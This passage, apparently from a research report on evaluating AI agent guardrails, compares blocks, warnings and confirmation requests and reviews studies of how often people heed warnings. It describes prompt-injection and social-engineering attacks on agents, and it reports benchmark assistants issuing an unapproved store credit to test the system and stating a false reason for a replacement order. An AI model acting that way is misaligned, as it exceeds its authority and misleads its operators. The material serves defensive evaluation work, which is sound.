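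Naik and colleagues report that their guardrails recovered 19.9% of the agents' failures at a false positive rate of 0.5%. This shows that agents can act on feedback. It weakens the third premise, because a developer has far more control over an agent than over a user. But these guardrails checked for ordinary errors, such as missing arguments and skipped or redundant tool calls, so the 19.9% does not estimate how often a warning to an agent would prevent harm.

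Feedback to an agent can also come too late, so reflection suits actions that the agent can undo. In a third TACT-Bench conversation, a customer claims that a supervisor has already approved a store credit. The assistant finds no record of the approval but issues the credit anyway to see whether the system will reject it. The call succeeds, sending $129.99 in store credit to the email address the customer chose, and the assistant takes this as proof that the approval existed. Feedback that arrived with the result might have corrected the assistant's reasoning, but the credit would already have gone out.

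### Warnings that proceed and requests that wait

The definition of a dismissible warning covers two designs. In the first, the action proceeds by default unless someone intervenes. The second is a confirmation request, where nothing happens until someone approves, as with Claude Code's prompt with "Yes" and "No" options. Both fit the definition because the action happens if the user chooses to go on.

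Whether a flagged action proceeds by default or waits for approval matters most when users do not respond. Suppose a system flags 100 harmful actions, and users approve 50, reject 20 and never answer the other 30. Then 80 actions happen if they proceed by default, but only 50 happen if they wait for approval.

| Recipient | Warning that proceeds by default | Confirmation request |
|---|---|---|
| User who is the attacker | Harm happens | Harm happens, because the attacker approves |
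| User who is the victim | Harm happens unless the user notices in time | Harm happens only if the user approves |
| User acting by mistake | Harm happens unless the user learns something new in time | Harm happens if the user still believes the action is safe |
| Nobody | Harm happens | Action never runs |
| Separate human reviewer | Reviewer may see it too late | Harm happens only if the reviewer approves |
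| The agent | Agent may correct itself, but only afterwards | Not much protection if the agent can approve its own action |

Confirmation requests work better than warnings when an agent is running unattended, but they work no better against attackers. An evaluator who labels both designs "warn" will therefore combine verdicts that can have opposite results.

Benchmarks often have no real user to answer a confirmation request, so the evaluator has to assume an answer. Kachuee and colleagues simulated no approvals and withheld every action that needed one, so a confirmation request counted as a block in their results. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* instead counted actions that received an ASK verdict as executed in its headline figures. A request for confirmation therefore counts as prevention in the first evaluation and as a failure to prevent in the second.

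Withholding every such action affects both of MAS-Guard's main results. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent model, the system reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.1% to 4.8%, while success on harmless tasks fell slightly, from 50.0% to 48.4%. If real users had answered, both final figures might be higher, since some users would approve harmful actions and most would presumably approve harmless ones.

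With four responses, an evaluator can draw the line between "allow" and "block" in three places. Counting only blocks measures the harm that the system stops regardless of what the user wants. Adding confirmations includes every action that cannot proceed without approval, which is the right count for an agent that nobody is watching. Adding reflections as well includes every violation that the system recognised.

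### Blocks that give way

If a product shows a screen titled "Blocked" with a "Run anyway" button, the screen is a confirmation request rather than a hard block. The extra step may deter some users, but the evaluator would have to measure that effect, as with any other warning.

A block that only an administrator can override is a hard block for the user and a confirmation request for the administrator. This improves security when the user is the attacker, because the user must then deceive the administrator. An evaluator can reasonably count this verdict as a block if the report states who can override it.

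Some blocks can be lifted even though they have no dismiss button. Policy-Guard, one of the guardrails in TACT-Bench, uses a language model to check each change the assistant proposes against the retailer's policy. In harmless conversations, it blocked 175 legitimate tool calls that it later allowed, once the assistant had completed a missing step such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. When only confirmation was missing, the block worked as a confirmation request, which an attacker can satisfy by typing "YES".

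Technical failures can have a similar effect. MAS-Guard lets an action through if its checks take longer than a set deadline, which was 45 seconds in the tests. Policy-Guard lets a call through when its own check fails, which happened 22 times with one of the assistants. An evaluator who wants to measure prevention should therefore record whether the action ran, not just the guardrail's verdict.

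### Whether a block settles the outcome

If a warning earns no credit because the outcome depends on what someone does next, the same objection may apply to blocks. A hard block prevents only one particular action. The agent might then finish the task safely, do harm another way, or give up.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested this by running the same attacks on six AI assistants with no guardrail, with Policy-Guard, and with Tool-Guard, which applies fixed rules written from the retailer's policy. When either guardrail blocks a call, it sends the assistant an explanation and a permitted next step. If the policy allows an alternative, such as a refund to an existing gift card, the customer asks for it once the tricks have failed, to test whether the assistant stays helpful.

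| Average over six assistants | No guardrail | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a forbidden or unauthorised action | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Attacks with no such action, but a legitimate request left undone | 22.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Attacks handled correctly | 60.7% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Harmless conversations with at least one block | – | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |

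Both guardrails cut forbidden and unauthorised actions by more than half. No such action occurred in 91.6% of attacks under Tool-Guard and 93.4% under Policy-Guard. Blocked calls do not run, so the remaining harm presumably came from calls the guardrails allowed.

These percentages cover all attacks, including those in which the guardrail never intervened. Depending on the assistant, Tool-Guard blocked something in 2.1% to 15.0% of attacks, and Policy-Guard in 9.6% to 38.6%. Most of the correctly handled attacks therefore involved no block, because the assistant refused without help.

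The second row hardly changes because a guardrail can block a forbidden refund but cannot make the assistant carry out the permitted one. After ten minutes of refusing a customer's tricks, an assistant may also refuse the customer's legitimate request.

In MAS-Guard's example with the identity-theft tool, three defences kept the tool from running, so all three got a perfect score for stopping the attack, but they affected the user's task differently. MAS-Guard blocked the injected instruction at the start, which also ended the user's original task. A second guardrail, ToolSafe, blocked the tool call later, but the agent never returned to the summary. The third defence blocks nothing and only marks untrusted text, and with it the agent could still use one of the two tools it needed.

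Blocking worked well in another example, where an attacker had instructed one agent in a team to put a real person's name in its code and to persuade the other agents to keep it there. MAS-Guard blocked the messages that contained the name and eventually let through a version of the code without it, so the team finished its task. A reflection would have let the first message, including the name, reach the other agents.

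Blocks in harmless conversations vary just as much. Tool-Guard blocked a call in 32 of 1,242 harmless conversations. All 32 blocks were correct, because each time the assistant had been about to do something the task did not authorise, usually with a tool the task forbade. An evaluator who scored whole conversations would still record 32 false positives. The average share of harmless tasks that the assistants completed even rose from 92.7% to 95.6%, probably because the explanations steered them back to the right action.

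Policy-Guard did much worse. Of the 374 calls it blocked in harmless conversations, 52 were unauthorised. Another 175 were legitimate calls that it later let through, so blocking them caused at most a delay. The remaining 147 were legitimate calls that it never approved. These occurred in 101 conversations, and the assistant failed to complete the task in 100 of them.

Blocks can also make an assistant give up early. In a harder set of conversations, the customer completes an honest request before starting the attack. Hashemi Rad and colleagues counted how often the assistant passed the customer to a human before finishing that request. With Policy-Guard, this number rose from 1 to 19 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 2 to 29 for GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 353 conversations each. The attack had not begun in these conversations, so the results exclude them, which accounts for part of Policy-Guard's apparent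 success.

All of these conversations come from 17 scenarios at one simulated retailer, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The conversations do show that a high block-only detection rate does not guarantee that an agent finishes its work safely. Blocks and warnings still fail differently, because the flagged action itself can cause harm after a warning, but only some other action can after a block. The case for treating them differently is therefore stronger when scoring single actions than when scoring whole conversations.

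### Objections to giving no credit

The most obvious objection is that some users do stop. If they do, giving warnings no credit understates how much harm the guardrail prevents. The size of the error depends on the heed rate, q, which is the probability that a warned user stops a harmful action. The prevention rate, the share of harmful cases in which the harm does not happen, is then:

prevention rate = blocked share + q × warned share

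Guard A, the invented guardrail from the counting-rule examples, blocks 60% of harmful cases and warns on 25%, so its prevention rate is 60% + q × 25%, where q is the share of those warnings that stop the user. The block-only rule is equivalent to setting q to 0, and the any-flag rule to setting it to 1. Both values are extreme, but the guardrail will prevent at least the block-only figure of 60% however its users respond to warnings.

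The heed rate also depends on who receives the warnings. Suppose attackers, who never stop, are behind 40% of the harmful cases on which Guard A warns, and the other 60% involve victims or people making mistakes, who stop half the time. The heed rate is then 0.6 × 50% = 30%, and the prevention rate is 67.5%. If attackers were behind all of the warned cases, the prevention rate would be 60%. The objection is therefore correct that zero credit is often too low, but it does not justify full credit. An evaluator cannot find the correct value by studying the guardrail alone.

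Another objection is that a warning leaves a record. Even if the user carries on, a security team can read the log, reverse the action or close the account. The sofa conversation shows why a separate record could be valuable. When the assistant shipped the replacement, it gave the reason as "technician total-loss determination", although no technician had inspected the sofa. The order would look valid to anyone who checked it. A guardrail's note that the inspection was missing would contradict the stated reason.

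This is a good reason to keep a record, but the benefit doesn't depend on warning the user, since MAS-Guard's shadow mode creates a similar record without showing any warnings. If a log entry counted as a detection, a guardrail that silently allowed and logged every harmful action would score 100%. The record helps prevent harm only if someone reads it in time to undo the action, which may be possible for a store credit but not for a leaked password. The any-flag detection rate is a fair measure of how complete the record is, so a vendor of a monitoring tool can reasonably report it.

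A third objection is that a warning may be the best response available in an ambiguous case like `old_reports`. It seems unfair to mark that warning as a miss because the folder later turned out to be important.

Under the block-only rule, the detection rate records what the guardrail stopped, not whether its decision was sensible, so it is not unfair to count a warning as a miss. A hospital's survival rate similarly includes patients who died even though their doctor made the best possible decision. An evaluator who wants to measure judgement needs test cases for which "warn" is the correct answer, and a test set with only harmful and harmless labels has none.

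A guardrail can also give a middle verdict when it is confident. In tests by Kachuee and colleagues, whether the system asks for confirmation or blocks depends on which classifier found the problem, not on how certain it was. They describe confirmation as particularly suitable for ambiguous or sensitive actions, but the classifier that triggers it is instructed to allow ambiguous cases and flag only clear ones, such as an action that the user never requested.

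The last objection is that the block-only rule gives developers an incentive to turn warnings into blocks. If a warning on a harmful case doesn't count as a detection, a developer can raise the detection rate this way, but users will then face more blocks on harmless work. With Guard A, the change would raise the block-only detection rate by 25 points and lower the pass rate by 8. The block-only rule does penalise over-blocking through the lower pass rate, but only readers who look at both rates will notice.

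Comparing guardrails by a single rate can be misleading. Of the two guardrails in TACT-Bench, Policy-Guard allowed harmful actions in 6.6% of attacks and Tool-Guard in 8.4%, so a buyer who looked only at attacks would choose Policy-Guard. But Policy-Guard interrupted more than nine times as many harmless conversations as Tool-Guard, and the assistants completed fewer harmless tasks with it than with no guardrail.

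Hashemi Rad and colleagues propose a score that penalizes this kind of over-blocking. They pair each attack with one or more harmless tasks that resemble it, such as a customer's request for the same refund through the proper process. An assistant earns credit for an attack only if it handles the attack safely and explicitly refuses the forbidden request. They then multiply that credit by the share of the paired harmless tasks the assistant completes, so an assistant that refuses everything scores zero. Tool-Guard raised the average score from 54.7% to 63.3%, while Policy-Guard raised it only to 56.8%.

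## How often people stop when warned

The harm a guardrail's warnings prevent depends on the heed rate, q, which is the probability that a warned user stops a harmful action. Published results imply heed rates from about 5% to more than 90%, so an evaluator who uses a rate from the wrong setting can make warnings look almost useless or almost as effective as blocks.

### What a study has to measure

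To measure the heed rate, researchers have to show people actions that the researchers already know are harmful, then count the refusals. The test should include harmless actions too, because someone who refuses everything has a heed rate of 100% but gets no work done.

Usage logs rarely meet the first requirement, because they record whether the user approved an action but not whether it was harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent, and an earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which users ought to approve, so we can't infer a heed rate of 3% or 7% from these figures.

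Suppose users answer 1,000 prompts and refuse 30, so the approval rate is 97%. If 10 of the prompts concern harmful actions, the heed rate could be anywhere from 0%, if users approved all 10, to 100%, if they refused all 10.

An approval rate puts an upper limit on the heed rate only when harmful actions are common. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts had concerned harmful actions, 30 refusals could have stopped at most 30 of them, so the heed rate could not have exceeded 30%.

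A high refusal rate can mislead in the same way. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is good evidence that people read plans more closely than command prompts, but a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

### Routine prompts and approval fatigue

Anthropic also ran a test that does measure the heed rate. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester clicked.

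The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a heed rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance would probably shift the heed rate by only about two percentage points either way.

The published counts also show how far the two overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
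| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. People therefore helped least with the commands that the classifier missed, perhaps because those commands also look harmless to people. If a guardrail blocks obvious dangers and warns only about less obvious ones, its users might refuse fewer harmful actions than a test with clearly dangerous commands would suggest.

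The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. But part of the fall might have occurred because testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have been more likely to reach 50, so the late group may have contained more careless people to begin with.

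Developers describe the same habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully. The 13.6% heed rate among Anthropic's testers is a reason to doubt that careful reading is so common, although the testers were different people and the survey answers are self-reported.

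Some users avoid permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A heed rate based only on the prompts people see will therefore overstate how much protection the prompts provide.

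Anthropic had an interest in these results because it used them to justify making auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in the test, so a reader can't tell how well either distinguished dangerous commands from routine ones. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own code, though knowing about the evaluation may have had the opposite effect. Even if the test setting halved how often people stopped, the true rate would be only about 27%.

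The company does not claim that human review is always this poor. In its earlier post, it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and in the newer one it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures leave out harm that people stopped, so they don't give a heed rate. The users in the two groups may also have been doing different work.

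### Actions that go beyond the user's request

People refused far more often in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel tasks. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, or actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

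Yan compared three ways of handling permissions:

- Every action: the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Model review: a model allowed eight actions and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- User rules: the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. An "ask" rule produced a prompt each time.

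| Condition | Participants | Prompts about overreach | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 34 | 238 | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Model review | 44 | 308 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User rules | 35 | 199 | 66.8% | 33.2% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. In the first two conditions, every participant saw a prompt for all seven cases of overreach. Under user rules, if someone had chosen "never" for deletions, the system automatically blocked the deletion of an old timesheet and showed no prompt. The count therefore left out the people most likely to refuse. Yan points out this selection effect and treats the comparison of approval rates as exploratory, although the study's main outcomes were preregistered, with the analysis plan recorded before data collection began.

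Selection doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Even with automatic blocks added to refusals, the user-rules condition stopped only 97 of 245 overreaching actions (39.6%). Yan also recruited extra participants for that condition alone after random assignment had ended, but found a similar gap in overall blocking without them.

Before the task, participants answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do, but their answers were a poor guide to what they did. In 56 cases, a participant in the user-rules condition had answered "never" about a type of overreach and later got a prompt for it. Participants approved it in 24 of those cases (43%). Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but asking people what they intend to do clearly can't replace counting how often they refuse.

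Some overreaching actions are also harmless. In the every-action condition, participants approved 88.2% of requests to call the airport and confirm the flight, but only 20.6% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call raises the refusal rate in that condition from 59.7% to 67.6%. Users might even welcome the suggestion of a lounge pass, so approving a request doesn't necessarily mean ignoring a warning.

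Several features of the study probably made people more attentive than they would be in everyday use. Yan told them their job was to make decisions, as if they were supervising a new assistant. They answered at most 18 prompts in about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue. In the every-action condition, they allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required, so they were not simply refusing everything.

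### What the prompt shows

A careful user may still approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out why it is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send `report.csv` to an approved auditor. The user has said that the auditor may receive only summary totals, but several steps earlier, instructions hidden in a vendor's note had led the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the file. The file name and recipient both look fine, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

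Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
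| The user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the last screen showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The screen left out that this broke the user's rule, so the volunteers still had to judge that for themselves.

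The extra information helped people distinguish unsafe requests from legitimate ones. From the first screen to the last, refusals of unsafe requests rose by about 31 points, while refusals of legitimate requests rose by about 6. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the benefit of reorganising them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

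The last screen also did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. A prompt can make it easier to trace what an agent has done, but a single statement may not be enough for the longest chains.

The study was not preregistered. Half of its requests were malicious, so volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. In everyday use, perhaps 10 requests in 1,000 would be harmful. At the rates for the last screen, a user would stop seven or eight of them but would also refuse about 140 harmless requests. Deciding on all 1,000 at 33 seconds each would take more than nine hours. The 75.8% figure is therefore better evidence of what people can do with good information and enough time than of what they will do at work.

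### Browser warnings in everyday use

The largest field data on warnings come from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million real warnings. It reported the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings users dismissed to continue to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
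| Phishing (the site may trick users into giving away passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot verify a secure connection) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing figures come close to measuring a heed rate. Both browsers based these warnings on a Google list of dangerous sites that had very few false alarms, so almost every click-through exposed someone to danger. The figures imply that users heeded 77% to 93% of these warnings.

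The SSL figures can't be converted this way. Browsers show SSL warnings when an attacker may be intercepting the connection, but also when a site is misconfigured. Chrome users continued past 70.2% of these warnings, and nobody knows how many of those decisions were mistakes. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code is hard to interpret for the same reason.

*Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes how Google later changed Chrome's SSL warning. The new version replaced a message about untrusted certificates with "Your connection is not private". It made the safe option a bright blue button and the unsafe one a dark grey text link. After the release, users heeded 62% of warnings, up from 37%.

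Surveys showed that people understood the new warning little better than the old one. More people stopped when they saw the new design, but it did not help them judge whether the danger was real, so it presumably also turned people away from sites that were only misconfigured. That may be acceptable for websites, but someone supervising an agent has to approve harmless actions as well as refuse harmful ones.

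Chrome could have stopped everyone by removing the option to continue. It keeps that option for malware warnings because, as *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues) explains, a determined user might otherwise turn off the protection entirely or open the site in a browser that doesn't block it. The users who start Claude Code without permission prompts suggest that this concern applies to agents too.

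### Why the rates differ

The frequency of warnings is probably a large part of the explanation. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings showed an average of about three in roughly five weeks. A tester in Anthropic's study could see more than 50 permission prompts in one session.

SSL warnings show a similar pattern. The most common type in Chrome appears when the browser does not trust the issuer of a site's certificate, and it made up 56% of the SSL warnings. Users clicked through 81.8% of these, compared with 57.4% of the less common warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked through the common type faster, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as a sign of fatigue.

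The reason a warning appears also matters. Claude Code's manual mode asks for permission for any type of action that needs approval, so the prompt is not evidence of danger. A malware warning appears only when a site is on a list of dangerous sites, which gives the user a much better reason to stop.

But asking only about suspicious actions may not be enough to make people refuse them. In Yan's model-review condition, seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 when participants decided on every action. Participants refused overreach slightly less often in the model-review condition, 53.9% compared with 59.7%. They knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, but the prompts described the actions in the same neutral words in both conditions. Flagging an action may have little effect unless the warning explains why it was flagged.

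Warnings based on suspicion can also become routine when harm is rare. Guard A, the invented guardrail from the counting-rule examples, warns on 25% of harmful actions and 8% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 actions that include 100 harmful ones, it would give 25 correct warnings and 7,992 false ones, or about 320 false warnings for every correct one. A user who has dismissed hundreds of false warnings has little reason to expect the next warning to be correct. Test sets with many harmful cases hide this problem, as do studies in which half the requests are malicious.

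People look more closely when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's whole C drive. A warning about a request that drastic would probably stop more people than a warning about an unfamiliar but ordinary-looking command.

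Low stakes can also distort an experiment's results. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox SSL warning on their bank's website. In real use, users clicked through 33% of the warnings in a later version with different wording. More than 40% of the laboratory participants said the setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe or because they wanted to finish the task. The same influences may have lowered the heed rate in Anthropic's test.

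Users also weigh a warning against what they already believe. Almuhimedi and colleagues studied 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome and found that users ignored 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before, compared with 13.1% of those about new sites. Trust in an agent might have a similar effect. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 57.0% said trust in a tool or its vendor made them more willing to approve its requests.

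The heed rate for the same warning can change over time. Over about a year, the daily click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning ranged from 7% to 37%. On one day in February 2013, an attack on an advertising network caused warnings to appear on popular sites such as YouTube. News outlets told people to take the warnings seriously, and the click-through rate fell from 15% to 8%. A heed rate measured once may therefore not hold after the product, its users or the news changes.

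### When to treat the heed rate as near zero

The heed rate is zero when the user is the attacker, or when an agent runs unattended and flagged actions proceed by default, so the evaluator doesn't need a study to estimate it in either case.

A value near zero is also reasonable for frequent, routine prompts in long coding sessions, where Anthropic's testers refused between about 5% and 17% of dangerous commands. Treating these rates as zero makes little difference. Guard A warns on 25 of its 100 harmful test cases, so at a heed rate of 5% the warnings would stop about one more harmful action than at zero, and at 13.6% about three more.

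Zero is too low an estimate of how often people stop when warnings are rare, specific and usually correct. Browser users heeded most malware and phishing warnings, so counting those warnings as worthless would ignore most of the protection they gave. Zero is also too low for a reviewer who has the relevant history and enough time to read it, as the volunteers in the approval-screen study did.

These better results don't justify assuming a high heed rate for a new guardrail. The browser data concern websites, and both studies in which users often refused agents' actions used short simulations with many suspicious actions. A vendor that wants credit for its warnings could adapt Anthropic's method by placing simulated harmful actions in ordinary sessions, with the guardrail's real warning attached. The harmful actions would have to be rare, with some appearing late in a session. The vendor would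 also need to report how often the same users refused harmless actions.

Until someone runs such a test, the number of false alarms roughly indicates which setting applies. If an agent guarded by Guard A took 600 harmless actions in one session, the user would get about 48 warnings. That is close to the point at which Anthropic's testers were refusing only about one dangerous command in 20.

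## Partial credit for warnings

On a harmful case, the block-only rule gives a warning no credit and the any-flag rule gives it full credit. An evaluator can also give partial credit. Antivirus testers have done this since at least 2012, because antivirus software sometimes asks the user whether to run a suspicious program, and the testers had to decide how much credit that prompt should get.

### Half credit in antivirus tests

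AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* describes how the Austrian lab tests antivirus products by sending protected computers to web addresses that carry live malware. If a product asks what to do, the testers always choose "Allow" or its equivalent. Separate monitoring software records what the malware changed, so the lab doesn't rely on the product's own account of events. Each case then falls into one of three groups:

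- Blocked: the computer stays clean, even if the product asked and the testers clicked "Allow".
- User-dependent: the product asked, the testers clicked "Allow", and the malware infected the computer.
- Compromised: the malware infected the computer and the user had no say in it.

Some prompts come too late to earn credit. If malware is already running when a firewall asks whether to let it use the internet, the lab does not count the prompt as protection. For the same reason, a warning that appears after an agent has emailed a file would earn no credit.

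The lab gives user-dependent cases half credit:

protection rate = blocked % + (user-dependent % / 2)

In AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test July-October 2024* (2024), Quick Heal blocked 441 of 471 threats, left the decision on 1 to the user and let 29 through. With half credit for the one left to the user, its protection rate was (441 + 0.5) / 471 = 93.7%. The amount of credit hardly matters here, since no credit would have given 93.6% and full credit 93.8%.

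Counting prompts as half mattered more for false alarms. Avast blocked 3 clean sites or files and asked the user about 10 more, so its false alarm score was 3 + 10/2 = 8. AVG blocked 4 and asked about 12, for a score of 10. AV-Comparatives lowers the award of any product with more false alarms than average, and the average score was 13. If the lab had counted every prompt in full, AVG would have had 16 false alarms against an average of 14 and, going by the published ranking table, would have dropped one award level.

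AV-Comparatives still gives half credit for threats left to the user. In its *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), Sophos blocked 195 of 200 threats, left 2 to the user and let 3 through. It scored 98.0%, the same as two products that blocked 196 and left none to the user. The chart in AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026), which covers consumer products, also has a "User-dependent" category.

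Older products left far more decisions to the user. The table shows five of the 21 products in AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test August-November 2012*, which used 2,006 threats. The lab published the half-credit figures, and the other two columns are calculated from its counts.

| Product | Blocked | User-dependent | Compromised | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
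| Avast | 1,915 | 65 | 26 | 95.5% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| ESET | 1,944 | 0 | 62 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Fortinet | 1,895 | 0 | 111 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Webroot | 1,807 | 154 | 45 | 90.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% |
| AhnLab | 1,871 | 0 | 135 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Webroot would have ranked last of the 21 products if prompts had earned no credit. Half credit put it just above AhnLab, and full credit would have put it ahead of eight products, including ESET.

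### What the half stands for

AV-Comparatives tells readers they can count a user-dependent case as protected or not, since the result depends on what each user would do. Half credit is a compromise between the two readings, and AV-Comparatives does not claim that half of all users would stop. The compromise is defensible if nobody knows what share of users heed the warnings. Webroot's true protection rate can be at most 3.8 points away from its half-credit score, whereas a score with no credit or full credit could be wrong by 7.7 points.

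Half credit also keeps a program from scoring well by warning on everything. Such a program gets a detection rate of 50% and a pass rate of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Half credit for warnings gives a developer no reason to issue one. Suppose a product estimates a 30% chance that a file is harmful. Blocking the file earns 0.3 points on average, and allowing it earns 0.7. A warning always earns 0.5, so allowing the file is better. At any other probability, the better of blocking and allowing still earns at least 0.5 on average, so a warning can tie with it but never beat it.

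Giving warnings only partial credit may suit AV-Comparatives. According to its *Summary Report 2025* (2026), a product must protect people well without making them decide whether something is harmful. Prompts on malware have become rare. In 2012, nine of 21 products had cases that depended on the user's decision, while in 2024 only one of 16 did, Quick Heal, with a single case. Vendors had other reasons to drop prompts, such as annoyed customers, so the scoring rule may explain little of the decline.

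A guardrail for an AI agent faces more ambiguous cases than an antivirus product does, and a rule that never rewards warnings is a poor test of whether they help. Giving a warning half credit also uses 50% for two different quantities, the share of users who stop when a case is harmful and the share who give up something they should have kept when it is harmless. In the approval-screen study by Hossain and colleagues, these two shares were far apart for the best screen, and using 50% for both would have hidden most of what that screen achieved.

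### Scoring the default answer

Testers at SE Labs, a British testing company, instead accept the product's default answer to a prompt, and behave like a "naïve user" only if there is no default (*Endpoint Protection Testing Methodology*, 2019). If a prompt defaults to "Block", SE Labs' testers will block the threat, while AV-Comparatives' testers will click "Allow" and may infect the computer. SE Labs' testers also record whether a prompt disappears or is answered automatically after a few seconds.

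Both labs assume how users respond to warnings rather than measuring it. AV-Comparatives assumes the user makes the worst choice but still gives the product half credit, while SE Labs assumes a passive user who follows the product's suggestion. The passive user is a reasonable model for an agent's confirmation request that defaults to "No" when nobody answers, but a bad one for people who have learned to click "Yes" to get on with their work.

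SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) also gives a small credit for alerts. A product loses five points if a threat compromises the computer, but only four if it detected the threat, because the user then knows and can take steps to secure the system. In the published totals, a product earns four points for each threat it detects and blocks. Malwarebytes, for example, stopped 99 of 100 threats and missed one, so it scored 99 × 4 − 5 = 391.

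The scale for one threat therefore runs from −5 to 4, and an alert that fails to prevent a compromise recovers one of those nine points, or about 11%, which is much less than half credit. This figure doesn't measure how often users heed warnings, because the alert may arrive after the damage. SE Labs acknowledges that the weights are a matter of opinion and publishes its raw counts so that readers can apply their own.

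For harmless programs, the lab grades prompts by their default answer and by how the product describes the program.

| What the product does with a harmless program | Points if it calls the program "unknown" | Points if it calls the program "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| Allows it without asking | 2 | 0.5 |
| Asks, with "allow" as the default | 1 | 0 |
| Asks, with no recommendation | 0.5 | −0.5 |
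| Asks, with "block" as the default | 0 | −1 |
| Blocks it without asking | −0.5 | −1.5 |

SE Labs then multiplies the points by 1 to 5 according to how popular the program is, so a mistake about Microsoft Word counts for much more than one about an obscure toolbar. AV-TEST, another antivirus lab, also records unnecessary questions about legitimate software, but treats them as a usability fault.

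A guardrail evaluator could use this scheme, since a prompt that recommends stopping probably makes more people abandon harmless work than a neutral prompt does. The weights would still be guesses. SE Labs' results for harmless programs in the 2026 test list only silent allows and silent blocks, so the finer grades did not affect the scores.

### Replacing the half with a heed rate

The fraction of credit given for a warning is easier to justify if it is based on how the people who receive warnings respond to them. The prevention rate replaces the half credit with the heed rate, q, which is the fraction of warnings that people heed. It equals the blocked share plus q times the warned share.

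For Guard A this is 60% + q × 25%. Guard B never warns, so it stays at 70% whatever q is. The two are equal when q × 25 = 10, or q = 0.4, so Guard A prevents more harm if more than 40% of warned users stop.
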